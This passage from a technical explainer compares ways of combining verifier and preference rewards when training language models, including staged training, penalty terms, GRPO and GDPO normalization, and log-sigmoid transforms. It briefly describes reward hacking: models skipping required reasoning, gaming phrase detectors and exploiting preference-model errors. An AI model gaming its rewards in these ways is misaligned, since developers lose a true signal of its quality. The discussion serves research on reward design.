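A developer can avoid choosing weights by never adding the two signals. The Chinese company StepFun did this for a 10-billion-parameter model that handles text and images. The company divided the training tasks into those with a definite answer and those without, and trained on them in separate stages (*STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report*, 2026).

The first stage lasted 600 steps and used tasks such as maths, charts and locating objects in images. For most tasks, GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, compared the response with the known answer. It could recognize equivalent formulas in different formats, and it penalized correct answers reached through faulty reasoning. To keep only tasks the model could judge reliably, StepFun had it verify each task four times and discarded any on which the verdicts differed. StepFun also sampled 24 responses per task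 and removed tasks on which all or none were correct.

The next stage lasted 300 steps and used open-ended requests. A preference model compared each response with one from a stronger model, reasoned about the two, and then gave a score. Training then returned to checkable tasks for another 500 steps, in which the model being trained learned to combine several of its own attempts.

With the four answers above, this approach would use only one column of the first table. A and B would tie if the prompt belonged to the checkable tasks, and C would win if it belonged to the open-ended ones. Scores on different scales are never combined, so neither can outweigh the other. The drawback is that answers to open-ended requests can still contain false claims. A travel guide has no single correct answer, but it can give the wrong opening hours, and a preference model may not detect the error. Training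 on preferences after training on checks could also undo some of what the model learned from the checks.

StepFun deals with part of this problem by adding penalties to the open-ended stage. An answer loses reward for mixing languages or sounding more certain than it should, and it gets a reward of 0 if it contains an invented reference or link. That last rule works like the product in the comparison above, since no preference score can make up for a fabricated source. The model's high benchmark scores come from its whole training, including 1.2 trillion tokens of text and images, so a developer can't tell from them how much the split between rewards contributed.

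### Subtracting penalties from a correctness reward

Penalties can also supplement a checker that has no preference model beside it. Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, trained small models on multiple-choice medical questions. The prompt asked for reasoning in a marked section, followed by the letter of the answer. A checker that looks only at the letter can't stop a model from skipping the reasoning or putting it in the wrong place. The reward therefore subtracts a penalty for each:

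reward = 1.0 · correctness − 0.5 · P_answer − 0.3 · P_structure.

Correctness is 1 for a right answer in the right format, 0 for a wrong answer in the right format, and −1 if both are wrong. P_answer measures how closely the reasoning section resembles phrases such as "the correct answer is", and it is 0 below a set threshold. P_structure is a fixed amount for writing too much before the reasoning section.

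Tarek and Beheshti set these weights by hand. If neither penalty term exceeds 1, the two can subtract at most 0.8, so a correct answer that earned the full point would still rank above a wrong one with perfect formatting. Penalties of 0.8 and 0.5 would have allowed a well-formatted wrong answer to outrank a correct one. HERO's limits also keep correct answers above wrong ones.

The team trained on 1,000 questions and tested on 200 from the same source and 200 from another. The table compares models trained with and without the penalties, and the results were mixed.

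| Model and test | Accuracy without → with penalties (%) | Format violations without → with penalties (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, same source | 34 → 40 | 23 → 5 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, other source | 19 → 19 | 45 → 20 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, same source | 41 → 42 | 11 → 6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, other source | 20 → 15 | 32 → 36 |

Qwen broke the format much less often on both tests, but Llama improved only on questions like those in its training data. On those questions, the untrained Llama model had even fewer violations, at 3%. The same detectors supplied the penalties and counted the violations, so a model could have learned to avoid the listed phrases without reasoning any better. In Tarek and Beheshti's study, volunteers preferred the penalized Llama model's answers to the untrained model's, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalties.

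### Normalizing each reward before adding

As in RewardAgent, a reward's spread can matter more than its weight. The preference scores of A to D have a standard deviation of 2.53, compared with 0.5 for the check, so preference has about five times as much influence on the raw sum. *Decomposer* (2026) points out that GRPO adds the rewards before dividing by the standard deviation, so a reward that varies a lot can dominate even when the developer meant the others to count.

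Changing the weight may then have almost no effect. Multiplying the preference score by 10 gives C an advantage of 1.21, and multiplying it by 100 gives 1.23, because GRPO divides out nearly all of the increase. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) found this in training, where one reward term dominated, changing its weight tenfold produced no trend, and training collapsed at every setting. Getting similar results with several weights therefore doesn't show that the balance between the rewards is unimportant.

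The opposite problem occurs when one reward rises as the other falls, because the sums can then be nearly equal. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) notes that dividing by their tiny standard deviation turns noise into large advantages.

*GDPO* (2026) changes the order of the steps by normalizing each reward before summing. It applies GRPO's advantage formula to each reward separately, then computes Σ w_k · A_k for each answer, where A_k is the result for reward k and w_k is that reward's weight. Finally, it normalizes these sums across all the answers in the training batch, so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger.

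The paper's main reason for the change is that a plain sum hides differences between answers. An answer that has its facts right but breaks a constraint gets the same total, 1, as an answer that does the reverse. *BalCapRL* (2026) proves that GRPO must give answers with equal totals in the same group equal advantages, whereas GDPO can separate them. Suppose a group has four answers, of which one passes only the fact check, two pass only the constraint check, and one fails both. GRPO gives the three partial successes the same advantage. GDPO's sums before the batch step are 0.73 for the answer with correct facts and 0.42 for each answer that met the constraint, because passing the fact check was rarer. This gives the model more to learn from, but the rarer success isn't necessarily the more important one. If meeting an unusual formatting request had been rarer, GDPO would have favored that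 over correct facts.

*GDPO* reports training a model to call software tools, with one reward for format and one for correctness. Both rewards reached higher levels than with GRPO, and the correctness reward kept improving throughout training. But both rewards are automatic checks, and a preference score is noisier, which makes normalizing it riskier.

For A to D, GDPO with equal weights gives 1.64, 0.46, 0.23 and −2.33. A now ranks first and both passing answers beat C, an improvement over the raw sum. But C still gets a positive value, so training would make this failing answer more likely. The next example is worse. Suppose the preference scores are almost identical:

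| Answer | Preference score | Check | Raw sum | GDPO before the batch step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 8.00 | Pass | 9.00 | 0.10 |
| F | 8.01 | Pass | 9.01 | 1.30 |
| G | 8.02 | Fail | 8.02 | 0.51 |
| H | 8.00 | Fail | 8.00 | −1.90 |

GDPO ranks G, which fails the check, above E, which passes, because G's preference score is 0.02 higher. It scales up meaningless differences in preference until they have as much influence as the check, so the raw sum does better here.

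*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that leaving out the division by the standard deviation improved both the quality and the variety of the trained model's answers when the reward came from a preference model, but made little difference on maths problems with a reward of 1 or 0. The paper's explanation is that closely spaced preference scores may differ only by noise, while every difference in an exact check is real. A developer could therefore divide the preference scores by their typical spread over many prompts to put them on a common scale without magnifying tiny differences on a single prompt.

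Normalizing each reward also doesn't prevent similar rewards from counting twice. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that correlated rewards reinforce each other in the sum. If two of three equally weighted, normalized rewards have a correlation of 0.9 and the third is independent, the two correlated rewards each have a covariance of 1.9 with the total, while the third has a covariance of 1. A preference model and a language-model judge that both score long answers higher could outweigh a fact checker in this way.

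Some proposals change only the final division. *CorrGRPO* (2026) keeps the total reward but replaces the number GRPO divides it by, so that a reward with a large scale has less effect on the size of the update. All the answers to a prompt share that number, so their order stays the same, and with a raw sum C would still come first. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), which trains models to act as caregivers for people with dementia, raises the related objection that GDPO treats safety as just one of five rewards, so good results on the other four can compensate for a safety failure.

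### Making a sum behave like "and"

The log-sigmoid transformation addresses this kind of compensation directly. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, call an answer good in some respect if people would prefer it to a reference answer. With r_ref for the reference answer's score, each reward becomes

u = log σ(r − r_ref).

By the Bradley-Terry formula, σ(r − r_ref) is the probability that the answer is good in this sense. Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the sum of several transformed rewards is the logarithm of the probability that the answer is good in every respect. This holds only if the judgments are independent given the prompt and the answer.

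Wang and colleagues compare two answers on two qualities, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. The first answer has a 90% probability of being good in each, while the second has probabilities of 45% and 99%. Their raw scores add up to the same total because the second answer's high score on one quality offsets its low score on the other. After the transformation, the probabilities of being good in both respects are 81% for the first answer and about 45% for the second, so the first scores higher.

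The transformation also reduces the reward for improving an answer that is already good. Going from a 99% to a 99.9% chance of beating the reference adds about 2.3 to the raw score. With a penalty weight of 1 for moving away from the starting model, the best possible trained model would favor the slightly better answer by an extra factor of about 10 under the raw score, but only 1.01 under the transformed reward. A model therefore gains little from exploiting the preference model's errors among high-scoring answers and more from improving its weak answers.

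The team tested this with two preference models, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, and a small version of Google's PaLM 2. They compared the transformed sum with the best of several weighted sums of raw scores, both in best-of-n selection with up to 191 answers and in reinforcement learning. An answer counted as a success if a larger preference model scored it above the starting model's median for both helpfulness and harmlessness. The transformed sum did better in both selection and reinforcement learning, and its lead grew when training moved the model far from its starting point. In separate runs on a single quality, the transformation also reduced known shortcuts, such as turning answers into lists or telling users to consult a professional.

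The choice of reference mattered. In tests on helpfulness, subtracting the reference score without the log-sigmoid changed nothing, and applying the log-sigmoid without a reference for each prompt made the results worse. A single reference for all prompts, like Ai2's single threshold of 7, can be too easy on some prompts and out of reach on others. Wang and colleagues instead sampled 64 answers to each prompt from the starting model and trained a small model to predict a suitable reference from those answers' scores.

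They didn't test a checker, but the same reasoning covers one if a developer can estimate how often its verdicts are right. Suppose 90% of passing answers and 10% of failing answers are correct, and the reference score is 7. Multiplying these figures by the preference probabilities gives:

| Answer | Preferred to the reference | Correct, given the check | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 73% | 90% | 66% |
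| B | 12% | 90% | 11% |
| C | 92% | 10% | 9% |
| D | 2% | 10% | 0.2% |

A wins easily, and C can't overtake it however high C's preference score rises, because C's combined probability can't exceed 10%. The rule also allows for a checker that often rejects correct answers. C would win if a failing answer were at least about 79% as likely to be correct as a passing one. Instead of choosing a weight, the developer has to measure how reliable the checker is, for example by labeling a few hundred passing and failing answers by hand. Like the earlier best-of-n calculation, this one assumes that errors in the two judgments are independent.
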